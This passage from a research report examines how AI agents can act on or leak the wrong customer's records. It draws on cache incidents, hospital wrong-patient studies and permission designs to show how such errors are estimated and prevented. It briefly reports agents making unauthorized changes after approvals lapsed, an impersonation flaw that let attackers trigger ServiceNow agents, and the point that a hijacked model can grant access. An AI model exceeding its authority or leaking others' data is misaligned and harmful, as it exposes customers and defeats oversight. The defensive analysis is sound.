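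That wording places the fault in Asana's server, not in the assistants that called it, but it doesn't identify what failed. Either the server didn't check that each record belonged to the requesting user's organization, or something went wrong before or after that check. Adversa AI, which sells security services for AI, lists the server's cache and memory shared between customers among the places where data may have leaked from one customer to another. A cache, which keeps copies of recently used data so that a server can answer faster, is a plausible source because caches caused both the ChatGPT and the Wyze incidents. Asana's description for investors mentions neither a cache nor shared memory. Asana promised customers a fuller report on request, so some may know more than the public.

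The number of affected customers is also an uncertain measure of how much data was exposed. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana told the news site BleepingComputer the bug had affected roughly 1,000 customers, out of more than 130,000 paying ones. But UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the server, so the 1,000 may simply be the number of organizations that had tried the five-week-old feature. Some may have had no data exposed, while others may have had many employees' work exposed. TechRadar also wrote that the tool "was leaking data for a month", but Asana's statements describe only a possible exposure.

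Asana did not notify customers of the bug until 16 June. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) includes a copy of the company's status page, which described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. During those eleven days, nothing on the page gave customers a reason to check whether their assistants had retrieved other customers' data.

Asana then asked customers to do that, and to delete any data that didn't belong to them. The clean-up depended partly on recipients recognizing another organization's data. That is easy if a task names an unfamiliar company, but harder if an assistant has already combined the task with the recipient's own in a summary of "my open tasks".

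### Two caches that mixed up their users

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in the software that connected its servers to their cache. Requests shared connections, and each request took the next reply in line.

Suppose one Maria, C-42, opens her account page. The server sends a request to the cache but cancels it before collecting the reply, which stays on the connection. When the other Maria, C-17, opens her own page, the server uses the same connection and sends her C-42's data.

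The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error. But if C-17's page expected account details and the leftover reply contained them, the result, in OpenAI's words, "appears valid, even if it belongs to another user". The invoice query without an owner filter can likewise return a valid-looking invoice that belongs to another customer.

The bug became much more visible on 20 March, when OpenAI changed its server, causing a spike in cancelled requests. For nine hours, some subscribers could see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits of a card number. Some confirmation emails also went to the wrong people. The bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers active in that window. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data somebody else actually saw was "extremely low", but didn't publish the number. It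 also could not rule out earlier exposures.

Wyze, which makes home security cameras, had a similar failure in February 2024. Its cameras went offline during an outage at Amazon's cloud service and then all reconnected at once. Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) explains that the load from these reconnections caused a newly added caching library to mix up which device belonged to which user. About 13,000 users received small still images from other people's cameras, and 1,504 tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the image, but some may have opened a video. CBS News (2024) reports the same figures and cause, citing Wyze's notice.

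According to Digital Camera World, a Wyze co-founder's first public count was "at least a dozen" users. The investigation raised that count about a thousandfold within days. The later figure still includes only the people who received strangers' images, not the households shown in them.

Both companies responded by checking ownership again after the cache returned data. OpenAI added checks that the data matched the user who had requested it. Wyze added a verification step before users could open videos, and stopped using the cache to look up which user owns which device. This last change matters because an ownership check that reads from a faulty cache can approve the mix-up it should catch. The same can happen when customer accounts have been wrongly merged.

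Both incidents happened without an attacker or a language model. They are good evidence that ordinary code can return a stranger's record to an honest user, and can do so for thousands of people within hours.

### An email address is not proof

ServiceNow sells software that organizations use to handle internal requests, such as those to an IT help desk. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* describes a flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform that could let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The UAE Cyber Security Council attributes the flaw to faulty logic for linking accounts and authenticating users.

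An attacker needed only an employee's email address to impersonate that employee to ServiceNow's virtual agent, according to AppOmni, the security company that discovered the flaw (Knowles, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, 2026). The attacker could then trigger AI agents as that employee, even if the employee was an administrator.

An email address is a better identifier than a name and postcode, because two employees normally can't share one. ServiceNow's software could therefore find the right account and still connect the wrong person to it, because it didn't require proof that the person in the conversation controlled the account. Knowing an employee's email address isn't proof, since colleagues, suppliers and anyone else the employee has emailed know it too.

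The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, and that it also gave the fix to customers who run the software themselves. SC Media's *ServiceNow patches critical AI Platform vulnerability enabling user impersonation* adds that nobody had observed an attack. The case therefore shows how a wrong match could have happened, but there is no count of people harmed. The lack of observed attacks is less reassuring for impersonation than for other attacks, because an impersonator's actions may appear in the logs under the employee's name.

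### A case that nobody has reported

None of these companies describes a language model that looked at several customers' records and chose the wrong one for an honest requester. Meta and Asana both blamed their incidents on faults in code, and the other three cases didn't depend on a model's choice. There seems to be no public report of a company blaming a model's choice of record for showing one customer another's data.

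Two reports come closer, but neither provides the missing case. Tangermann writes that, according to The Information, an AI agent used inside Meta exposed sensitive user data to people who weren't authorized to see it. That summary doesn't mention an outside attacker, but it also doesn't indicate that the agent confused two records. The agent could just as well have opened the right data to too many people.

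Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera, which sells data-security software, describes them as examples of harm to production environments, the live systems that a business runs on. That harm can take many forms, such as a deleted database, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents mix up customers.

### Why such errors go unreported

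The absence of such cases from the reports does not show that models rarely choose a stranger's record. Suppose the billing company's log contains these two entries.

| Time | Caller | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Support agent | `get_invoice(id="INV-2055")` | OK |
| 10:07 | Support agent | `get_invoice(id="INV-2060")` | OK |

The log entry for 10:07 would look the same whether the agent correctly showed C-42 her own invoice or showed it to C-17, because the agent uses a service account and the log doesn't include the requester. The call has a valid identifier, an authorized caller and a successful result, so nothing would trigger an alarm. To find the error, somebody would have to match the entry to the conversation and compare the two customer numbers. OpenAI had to combine several sources of data to work out whom its bug had affected, even though it knew what the bug was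 and when it had been at its worst.

The person who receives the wrong record may not notice either. Wyze's customers complained because they could easily tell that the pictures weren't of their own homes. C-17 would see an invoice with her own name and postcode on it. She might notice the wrong street or an unfamiliar purchase, but she might also assume that she had forgotten an order, especially if the agent gave her only an amount and a due date. C-42, whose data it is, would have no way of knowing, because her invoice hasn't changed and she wasn't part of the conversation. The Instagram victims, by contrast, had a strong reason to complain because their passwords no longer worked.

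Scale also affects which incidents become public. A cache bug can affect thousands of people in one morning, which produces a burst of complaints and then an official explanation. A model may pick the wrong invoice for one customer on Tuesday and for another three weeks later. Each complaint would probably reach a support employee, who could send the correct invoice and close the ticket without anyone connecting the two errors.

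Even when a company reports an incident, the cause may be hard to determine from the published notice. The Maine Attorney General's online entry for the Instagram breach describes it only as "Other" and doesn't list the kind of information acquired. Asana's "flaw in the implementation" could refer to anything from a missing filter to a bad cache. A researcher searching such notices for cases where a model chose the wrong record could miss one.

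The lack of well-documented complaints is some evidence that widely used agents don't regularly show people invoices with unfamiliar names on them. ChatGPT and Wyze users noticed strangers' data quickly, and customers like to post screenshots of a company's embarrassing mistakes, so somebody would probably have documented the problem by now. The evidence is much weaker for namesakes, records without a name, and details that an agent has combined with other information in an answer.

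Companies also have to decide which fault to call the cause. If Maria's agent showed her INV-2060, the engineers would find that the model had picked the wrong invoice and that the server had let it through. They would probably fix the server, because a permission check is easier to repair and test than a model's judgment. They would then give a missing check as the cause in their incident report, as Meta did, and might not mention the model's choice.

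## How often does it happen in real use, and how can a team measure it?

No company seems to have published how often its agent acts on the wrong person's record. Ahmed's paper on agents that query company databases includes no measurements from deployed systems. Incident reports don't supply a rate either, since most of these errors would probably never lead to a report.

Test results can't be used as real-world rates because the tests start from a collision. Zhao and colleagues gave every requester in their simulated shop a namesake, and agents wrote to a namesake's account in 23.2% of conversations. To estimate a real rate, a team also has to know how often its own customers' requests run into a collision.

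### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals have for years measured a similar human error, in which a doctor enters a drug order in the wrong patient's record. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports once suggested that this happened about nine times a year in an average hospital.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found many more wrong-patient orders by searching the ordering system's records. The search flags any order that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for another patient within the next 10. For example, a doctor might order an antibiotic for one patient at 10:00, cancel it at 10:02, and order it for a different patient at 10:03. The doctor probably meant the second patient all along. When the researchers asked the clinicians about 223 flagged events, 170 (76%) turned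 out to be wrong-patient orders.

Using this method, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one in six clinicians placed at least one wrong-patient order. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for 2018, with 11,537 flagged events among 21.4 million orders, or about 54 per 100,000. Some of these are presumably false alarms.

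The method finds only mistakes that a clinician noticed and corrected within minutes, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount.

### What the hospital trials changed

Adelman and colleagues also tested two prompts in a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. The table shows the odds of a flagged order with each prompt, relative to the odds for clinicians who saw no prompt.

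| What the clinician had to do first | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Click once to confirm the name, gender and age on the screen | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Type the patient's initials, gender and age | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Typing probably worked better because a clinician can click without reading. Typing added 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, and most of the errors still happened.

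In 2019 Adelman's group published a second trial, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*. Half of its 3,356 clinicians could open only one patient's record at a time, and the other half up to four. The table shows how many sessions per 100,000 included a flagged order.

| Setting | One record at a time | Up to four records |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 |
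| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| All settings | 90.7 | 88.0 |

These rates are per session, not per order, and sessions averaged 2.7 orders, so the rates aren't comparable with the 58 per 100,000 above.

Limiting clinicians to one open record made no measurable difference, but the comparison was weakened because clinicians who could open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions. A US safety guide has nevertheless dropped its advice to show one record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* explains that such limits also led clinicians to use risky workarounds, such as logging in as a colleague.

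The rate was more than 20 times as high for inpatients as for outpatients, so the setting made a far larger difference than the limit or either prompt. An agent's error rate could vary just as much between settings such as a customer website and a telephone support desk, and an overall average would not show this.

Making records look less alike also helped. A newborn intensive care unit described by Columbia University replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", which include the mother's first name. The odds of a flagged order fell by 36%, although this was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* also links photographs in the record to fewer errors. It notes that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but the rest could still come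 to about 600,000 orders a year in the United States.

These figures give a sense of scale but don't predict how often an agent would err. Many of the hospital errors happened because an interruption left the clinician in the wrong record, and a lookup wouldn't confuse two Marias that way. In a more similar case, reported by KFF Health News, a hospital employee mistakenly opened Grace E. Elliott's account when Grace A. Elliott came in for a shoulder replacement.

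### How many people share a name and birth date?

In 2016 a Houston health system had 2,488 records for patients named Maria Garcia, and 231 of them had the same birth date, according to Undark's *Why Is it So Hard to Match Patients With Their Medical Records?* (2019). The health system also found nearly 70,000 cases where two or more patients shared a first name, last name and birth date. But *Advancing a Nationwide Patient Matching Strategy* (2018) points out that some of the Maria Garcia records are probably duplicates.

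*Measuring the Degree of Unmatched Patient Records in a Health Information Exchange* (Zech, Husk and colleagues, 2016) largely avoided this problem by using a US government file of deaths, which lists each person under a separate Social Security number. Among 85.8 million people, 1.19% shared their full name and birth date with somebody else in the file. In a random sample of 11.2 million, only 0.18% did.

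The percentage rises with the size of the file because each person has more potential namesakes. If it stays proportional to file size in smaller files, a company with a million customers would have a rate of about 0.02%. Using postcodes instead of birth dates could give a quite different result, since a father and son may share a name and postcode but will hardly ever share a birth date.

Zech and colleagues compared the sample with a New York network that links patient records across hospitals and clinics. The network averaged 1.124 patient numbers per combination of name and birth date, while the sample averaged 1.001. They concluded that the network had probably split many patients' records between two or more numbers.

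When a company counts matching accounts in its own database, most of the matches may likewise come from customers who opened a second account. If Maria had two accounts and the agent opened the wrong one, the agent could miss INV-2055 but would not show her anyone else's data. The company therefore needs to separate duplicate accounts from real namesakes before using the count as a collision rate.

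### What the UK regulator counts

In 2023, organizations reported 1,744 cases of data emailed to the wrong recipient and 690 of data posted or faxed to the wrong recipient to the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Beyond Encryption, which sells email security, tabulated these figures from the counts the ICO publishes.

Misdirected email made up 16% of all reported incidents that year. The law firm Chubb Bulleid reports 18% for the first quarter of 2024, and Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) reports 21% for the last quarter. In Guernsey, which has its own regulator, misdirected email was still the most common type of breach in early 2026, according to ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*.

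These percentages are shares of reported incidents, not error rates. Nobody knows how many emails the organizations sent, and the share would rise if other breaches became rarer. The ICO (2024) also cautions that its data covers only incidents that somebody discovered and reported.

Maria's case would fit another ICO category, "Data of wrong data subject shown in client portal", which covers personal information that appears in another person's online account. The category applies whether the cause is an agent, a cache or a clerk, so even a separate count for it would not show how often agents cause the problem.

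### An estimate for a million requests

There is no published rate, but a team can make a rough estimate. In the example below, the last two percentages come from the retail test and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Share | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | – | 1,000,000 |
| The agent looks the customer up by name | 30% (assumed) | 300,000 |
| Another customer fits the same details | 0.2% (assumed) | 600 |
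| The lookup returns the other customer first | 50% (assumed) | 300 |
| The agent writes to the wrong account | 23.2% of the 300 | about 70 |
| The agent leaks the other customer's data | 92.7% of the 300 | about 278 |

The last two rows overlap, because an agent can do both in one conversation, so their sum isn't the number of people affected.

The assumed collision rate of 0.2% is close to the 0.18% that Zech and colleagues found for 11.2 million people. The 50% chance that the lookup returns the wrong person first is reasonable if exactly two customers share the details and both contact the company equally often. If three customers shared them, the lookup would return the wrong person first for two of the three, or 67% of the time.

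The figure of 70 writes is probably too high for a service where most customers only want to look something up. The retail customers wanted to cancel, return or change something, whereas an agent has no reason to write anything when a customer asks for "my last invoice". It can still leak data by showing another customer's invoice.

The number of errors is proportional to the collision rate. The effect of an object-level check depends on which calls it covers. In the table, the check compares each record's owner with the logged-in customer.

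| Collision rate | Object-level check | Wrong-account writes | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | None | 7 | 28 |
| 0.2% | None | 70 | 278 |
| 2% | None | 696 | 2,781 |
| 0.2% | On changes only | 0 | 278 |
| 0.2% | On lookups and changes, for 90% of requests | 7 | 28 |
| 0.2% | On lookups and changes, for every request | 0 | 0 |

Checking only changes does not reduce the leaks, because the lookup has already given the other customer's data to the model. The zeros also require a login that identifies the customer independently. Without one, as in the retail test, a check could compare C-42's invoices with C-42's own customer number and let them through.

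The estimated leak rate of 278 per million requests is about 28 per 100,000. That is lower than the hospital rate of 58 per 100,000 orders, but it doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes than doctors. The leak rate is based on made-up inputs. Also, clinicians corrected most of the hospital errors before they reached the patient, while a leak has by definition reached the wrong customer.

### Logging whose record it was

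A team can replace the assumed inputs with its own numbers if its logs are detailed enough. A useful log entry for Maria's request would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Requester | C-17 |
| Phrase | "my last invoice" |
| Candidates | INV-2055 (C-17), INV-2060 (C-42) |
| Choice | INV-2060 |
| Owner of the choice | C-42 |

A simple query can then find every request where the record's owner is not the requester. For support employees and accountants, the query would have to compare the owner with the customer named in the task instead. The list of candidates shows whether the lookup missed the right invoice or the model didn't choose it. Ahmed recommends recording these intermediate decisions for the same reason, and scoring the choice of record separately from the permission check.

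A team could also adapt the hospital method to agents by searching for conversations in which the agent acts on one customer's record and then repeats the action on another's within a few minutes. Most corrections will not involve a mistaken customer. In the data from Spector and colleagues, only 3% of the orders that clinicians cancelled within 30 minutes were flagged as wrong-patient orders. The team would therefore need to read a sample of the conversations it finds and report how many contain real errors, as the hospital researchers did through interviews.

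This search would miss an error that nobody corrected, such as C-17 reading INV-2060 without noticing the strange purchase. Comparing the requester with the invoice's owner would catch it, unless a faulty lookup or a bad merge had recorded the wrong customer as the requester.

### Planting customers who collide

Testers can avoid that problem by inventing the customers, because they then know who is asking and which record is right. They create two customers with the same name and postcode, give them different invoices, and have each one ask the agent for "my last invoice". The name should not belong to a real customer. If the testers used the name Maria Lopez, the real customer C-17 might receive a test invoice, or a test customer might receive hers.

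The test has to use the company's real lookup code, since what the lookup returns largely determines what the agent does. Testers should run each request with each customer listed first in the database, because a lookup that returns the first match will look perfect if the requester always comes first. They also need runs in which no other customer shares the requester's name, to see how many tasks the agent completes normally.

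Each customer's data should contain a string that appears nowhere else, such as an invoice line for a "kestrel lamp 7731". If that string turns up in the other customer's conversation, the agent has leaked data. The testers should search the lookup results as well as the agent's messages, to find cases where the model received the data but did not repeat it. An exact search misses paraphrases, as it did in the *EAIR* test, but giving each customer an unusual amount and date makes a paraphrase easier to recognize.

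Zhao and colleagues recommend using a simulated customer who can answer the question that distinguishes the two accounts. Otherwise an agent can ask a sensible question and still fail because the customer doesn't know the answer. They also recommend scoring wrong-account writes, leaks and completed tasks together. With their original simulated customer, agents that received a full list of matches completed 49.5% of tasks, but only 33.9% of conversations were "clean", meaning that the agent completed the task without a wrong-account write or a leak. An agent that refused every request would have no writes or leaks, but none of its conversations would be clean because it would complete no tasks.

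A small experiment by Ahmed also shows why correct answers aren't enough. Two agents, one with added permission and ambiguity checks, were given the same 21 questions about invented data. On the questions both answered, each was right 90% of the time. But the agent without the checks broke the access policy seven times, and the other never did.

### What zero errors can show

Seven violations in 21 questions are plainly too many, but zero in 21 doesn't prove that an agent is safe. If an agent errs with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

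(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 14% for 21 tests and 0.1% for 3,000 tests. A single error in 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

If 3,000 planted collisions produce no leaks, the agent probably leaks in at most 0.1% of collisions for the kind of request tested. With the assumed 600 collisions per million requests, that is fewer than one leak per million requests.

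A team that reviewed 3,000 ordinary requests instead would learn much less, because only about two of them would involve a collision. Even if the agent leaked at the full estimated rate of 278 per million requests, the team would have a 43% chance of finding no leaks.

The 3,000 tests also have to be independent. Testing one pair of customers 3,000 times mostly repeats a single test, since the lookup will return the same account each time. The testers need many pairs, with different names, wordings and numbers of invoices, in proportions similar to those in real requests. They also have to rerun the tests whenever the model, its instructions or the lookup changes, because the old result applies only to the version tested.

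## Should resolving a reference count as a permission check?

Engineers disagree about whether the step that turns "my last invoice" into INV-2055 should also decide whether the agent may open that invoice. In capability security, an agent has permission to use any record it can find, so an agent working for Maria (C-17) could find only her invoices. With a reference monitor, the agent may pick any record, and a separate component checks whether it has permission to open it. Several designs from 2026 also check whether the record fits the task, because an accountant with permission to open invoices for two people named Maria could still open the wrong one.

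Resolving a reference can serve as a permission check for an ordinary customer, provided that ordinary code, rather than the model, limits the search. It can't serve as one for people who handle many customers' records, because they have permission to open the wrong record as well as the right one.

### Records the agent cannot name

In most business software, a program can name a record that it has no permission to use. Anyone can type INV-2060, so the server has to look up separately who may open it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the usual way to do this, an access control list, which records who may use each resource. The paper contrasts these lists with capabilities, a kind of token that already existed when Hardy used the compiler story to argue for it. In the version Miller and colleagues prefer, a program can reach a record only through such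 a token, so it can't name a record that it may not use. They call this property "No Designation Without Authority". The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's version, "don't separate designation from authority".

When Maria logs in, the application's code could create two tokens, one for INV-2041 and one for INV-2055, and give the agent only those. The agent could still choose INV-2041 by mistake, but it would have no token for INV-2060, and inventing a number such as INV-2056 would not give it access to any invoice.

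Miller and colleagues also object to what they call ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself whenever a suitable person walks up. A service account gives an agent this kind of authority, because the agent never has to state that it is acting for C-17.

Requiring a program to select a key doesn't solve the problem if the program can try every key until one works. An accountant's agent with a token for each client could do that and open C-42's invoice while working on C-17's books. Miller and colleagues therefore want a program to keep track of what each key is for, which is already close to tying permission to a task.

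Capabilities also leave a gap when a person makes the request. Typing "my last invoice" doesn't prove which invoices that person may see. Some component has to turn the words into a token, and if it searches the whole company's invoices, it can issue a valid token for INV-2060. The application therefore has to build the set of tokens from the customer number in the login before the model reads the request.

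Ahmed applies a similar rule to agents that query company databases. The user's permissions must limit the candidates before the agent shows any of them, and nothing the model writes may give the user access to more data. These permissions cover which customers, business areas, and fields the user may ask about. A support employee might have access to C-17 and to billing, for example, but not to C-17's card number. Ahmed wants code outside the model to enforce these permissions, so limiting the search doesn't require trusting the model with them.

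### When the newest invoice is hidden

Searching only permitted records can change what a request means. In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004) distinguished two ways for a database to handle a query that covers data the user may not see. In the Truman model, the database answers from the permitted records alone, without telling the user. In the non-Truman model, it either runs the query unchanged or rejects it.

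Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, write the Truman rule as

Qₛ(D) = Q(Dᵤ),

where Q is the user's query, D is the whole database, Dᵤ is the part the user may see, and Qₛ is the query that the database actually runs. In their example, a student named Alice may see only her own grades and asks for the highest grade in a course. She gets her own highest grade and may conclude that she is the best in the class. Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, gives the example of a student who asks which students have higher grades and gets an empty list.

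The same thing can happen with invoices. Suppose C-17 has disputed INV-2055, and front-line support staff can't see disputed invoices. She phones to ask when her last invoice is due, and an employee asks the agent for C-17's last invoice.

| Model | What the database does | What Maria hears |
|---|---|---|
| Truman | Leaves out INV-2055 and returns INV-2041 | Her last invoice is due on 31 December |
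| Non-Truman | Rejects the query | The employee has to transfer her call |

Under the Truman model, nobody sees a record they shouldn't, but Maria gets the wrong date and may miss the real deadline of 12 December.

The non-Truman model avoids that error by rejecting some queries outright. In Rizvi and colleagues' version, a query is valid only if the user could get the same answer from the data they may see. Undisputed invoices look the same whether or not a newer, disputed one exists, so they don't show which invoice is the last. A strict database would therefore reject the employee's query for every customer, including those with no disputes. One advantage is that a rejection doesn't reveal whether a particular customer has a dispute, but an agent that refuses all such questions would be of little use to a help desk.

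The company could avoid most of these refusals by letting support staff see a disputed invoice's number and issue date but not its contents. The agent could then identify INV-2055 as the last invoice and say who can open it. If even the number must stay secret, the agent could use one of Ahmed's options for partly permitted questions, which is to answer from the permitted data and explain the restriction. It could truthfully say "the latest invoice you can open is INV-2041", but "the last invoice is INV-2041" would be false.

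Deciding whether a query is valid is hard in general. Kanza and colleagues note that it may be undecidable for ordinary databases, so that no program could give the right answer for every query. In *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, Zhang and Mendelzon studied a query comparison that a validity test needs. An invoice agent with a few fixed lookups mostly avoids this problem, because a developer can work out once, for each lookup and each kind of user, whether the filter changes the answer.

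For Maria, the filter doesn't change the answer, because "my" already limits the request to her own invoices. Silent filtering can even repair a programming error. The query without the owner line would fetch the newest invoice in the whole company. A Truman database would add the missing condition and return INV-2055, the invoice Maria wanted, whereas a non-Truman database would reject the query.

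The same filter could give an accountant the wrong invoice. Suppose both Marias were clients, but C-42 withdrew her permission last week. The accountant, who hasn't noticed, asks for "Maria Lopez's last invoice" and means C-42's. The filter removes C-42, so the agent returns the other Maria's invoice, INV-2055. Ahmed's rule would allow this because it lets the agent automatically accept the only match the user has permission to see. The filter protects C-42's data, but it also hides the second match, which might have prompted the agent to ask which Maria the accountant meant.

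### A check outside the model

A reference monitor is a component that intercepts every request for a record and decides whether to allow it. The idea comes from studies for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, including Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). Users must not be able to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and it should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

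A language model is poorly suited to checking permissions because it isn't small and a sentence hidden in a document can change its decisions. Dantuluri and Sundi write, "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." They therefore propose judging an agent system by whether the agent is unable to exceed the authority somebody explicitly gave it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

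To show that a separate check is practical, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote one in about 160 lines of code. Every tool call passes through the check, which compares it with a signed token that limits what the agent may do. The check stopped 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model's response time. A stolen token did work when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The test shows that such a check is fast and can work as intended, but because Dantuluri and Sundi designed both the defense and the attacks, it doesn't show that the check would withstand attacks devised by others.

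The best argument for a separate check is that developers tend to add new routes to the same data. Suppose the company limits its invoice lookup to the logged-in customer and has no other check. A year later, a developer adds a tool that takes an invoice number and returns a PDF. A customer who types "download INV-2060" now gets a stranger's invoice, because the request bypasses the lookup. A permission check on the invoice itself would cover both tools.

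The argument about auditing is a good reason not to let the model decide who may see what, but it is a weaker reason to keep the permission check out of the lookup. A customer filter in a database query is also short, ordinary code that people can read and test. Someone can therefore accept everything Dantuluri and Sundi say about models and still put the permission check in the lookup.

A separate check also has a practical weakness, because it can block the wrong invoice but can't find the right one. If the agent searches all invoices and picks INV-2060, which belongs to C-42, the check refuses the call, but Maria still doesn't have her invoice. A limited search would have found it. The two work well together, since the limited search finds the right invoice and the check catches requests that bypass the search.

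They don't provide two independent protections, however, because a faulty merge of the two Marias' accounts would defeat both.

### Permission for one request

If Maria asks the agent to pay her last invoice and it pays INV-2041 instead, neither a limited search nor an ownership check would stop it, because both invoices are hers. To catch the error, the system has to compare the agent's action with her request.

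In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this called PAuth. OAuth is the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf in another. An OAuth permission usually covers a kind of action, such as making transfers, without specifying the amount or recipient. PAuth instead treats the user's request as the permission, such as a request that an agent pay a quarter of the balance on a Citi card from a Chase account.

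1. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it.
2. A language model at each bank translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code then derives from that program the exact call that the bank should expect.
3. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure.
4. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates a quarter of $400, and accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. If the agent tries to send $101, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user first.

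For Maria's request, the billing server might derive this rule, in simplified form:

`get_invoice(newest(list_invoices("C-17")).id)`

The server would accept a call for INV-2055 but challenge calls for INV-2060 and INV-2041, even though an ownership check would allow the one for INV-2041.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth allowed all the tasks and stopped every deviating call to ask the user. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and each server has to pay for its own translation.

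However, the researchers had first rewritten the unclear tasks. One original task asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and the rewritten version named the channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. The other 29 needed the user's approval because they left some value open or pointed to a file or message. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume the request is clear. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that PAuth can hold an agent to a clear request, but little evidence of how it handles unclear ones.

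One of PAuth's examples shows the difficulty. A user asks the agent to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". PAuth's rule searches the ten most recent transactions, takes the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00, and allows a refund only to its sender. It verifies that such a payment exists, but not that there is only one, or that the sender is a friend. If two people had each sent 10.00, the rule would pick one without asking the user to confirm, much as tau-bench's lookup picks one of two customers.

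So PAuth still resolves the reference, but on the server, and the result becomes the permission. If the server's model took "last" to mean the latest due date, the server would allow INV-2041 and query INV-2055. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless because a wrong rule would rarely match a wrong call. That is convincing for random errors in account numbers and amounts, but less so for "last", because the agent and the server may use similar models that make the same mistake.

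*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping language out of the permission check. In its design, people list the permitted actions and records for each task in advance, and the service checks every call against that list, which the model can't extend. This is easier to trust than a translated request, but a company that handles a million invoice questions can't write a million lists by hand. A person or program would first have to work out that Maria's list should contain INV-2055.

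### Paying the invoice that Maria approved

An agent can also get approval for one action and carry out another. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

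Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, a check made when a change takes effect. For example, an agent has approval to update ticket 42 but sends an update for ticket 99. The approval is genuine and neither ticket has changed, but the service rejects the update because the approval names a different ticket. If Maria had approved a payment of INV-2055, the same check would reject a payment of INV-2041.

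The check requires a complete justification. The approval must still be in force and name the exact change, and the request must match it. The facts behind the approval must still hold, any earlier steps must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work that the agent is on. If C is the set of available justifications, the rule is

there is a J in C such that J meets every condition.

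The order of the words matters, because a weaker rule could take each condition from a different justification. Suppose one approval covered version 7 of a ticket and is still in force. The ticket has since changed to version 8, and the owner approved that version but then revoked the approval. A check based on the weaker rule could combine the first approval's active status with the second's version number and allow a change that nobody currently approves.

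In one experiment, agents fixed bugs and tried to publish the fixes to the live system after the owner had revoked permission. A service that checked only whether the files had changed allowed all 12 publications, while one with the full check allowed none. With LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, the check blocked 28 writes that succeeded without it. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

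In a separate set of tasks, five models had the authorization rule but mostly made unauthorized changes if nothing alerted them that an approval had lapsed, even when they could have looked it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these changes for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

Commit-time authorization has two important limits for invoice agents. It covers lasting changes, such as payments and edits, but not information the agent has already disclosed. Showing C-42's invoice to C-17 needs a different check, made when the data leaves the server. Commit-time authorization also doesn't check whether an approval rests on a mistaken assumption. If the agent asks "Pay INV-2041?" and Maria agrees because she assumes this is her last invoice, the payment goes through even if it isn't.

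### Evidence before two Marias become one

All of these checks depend on the company knowing which invoices belong to which customer. An agent can corrupt this knowledge when it merges or splits records based on its own judgment of who is who. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (Beránek, 2026) proposes a guardrail for that step.

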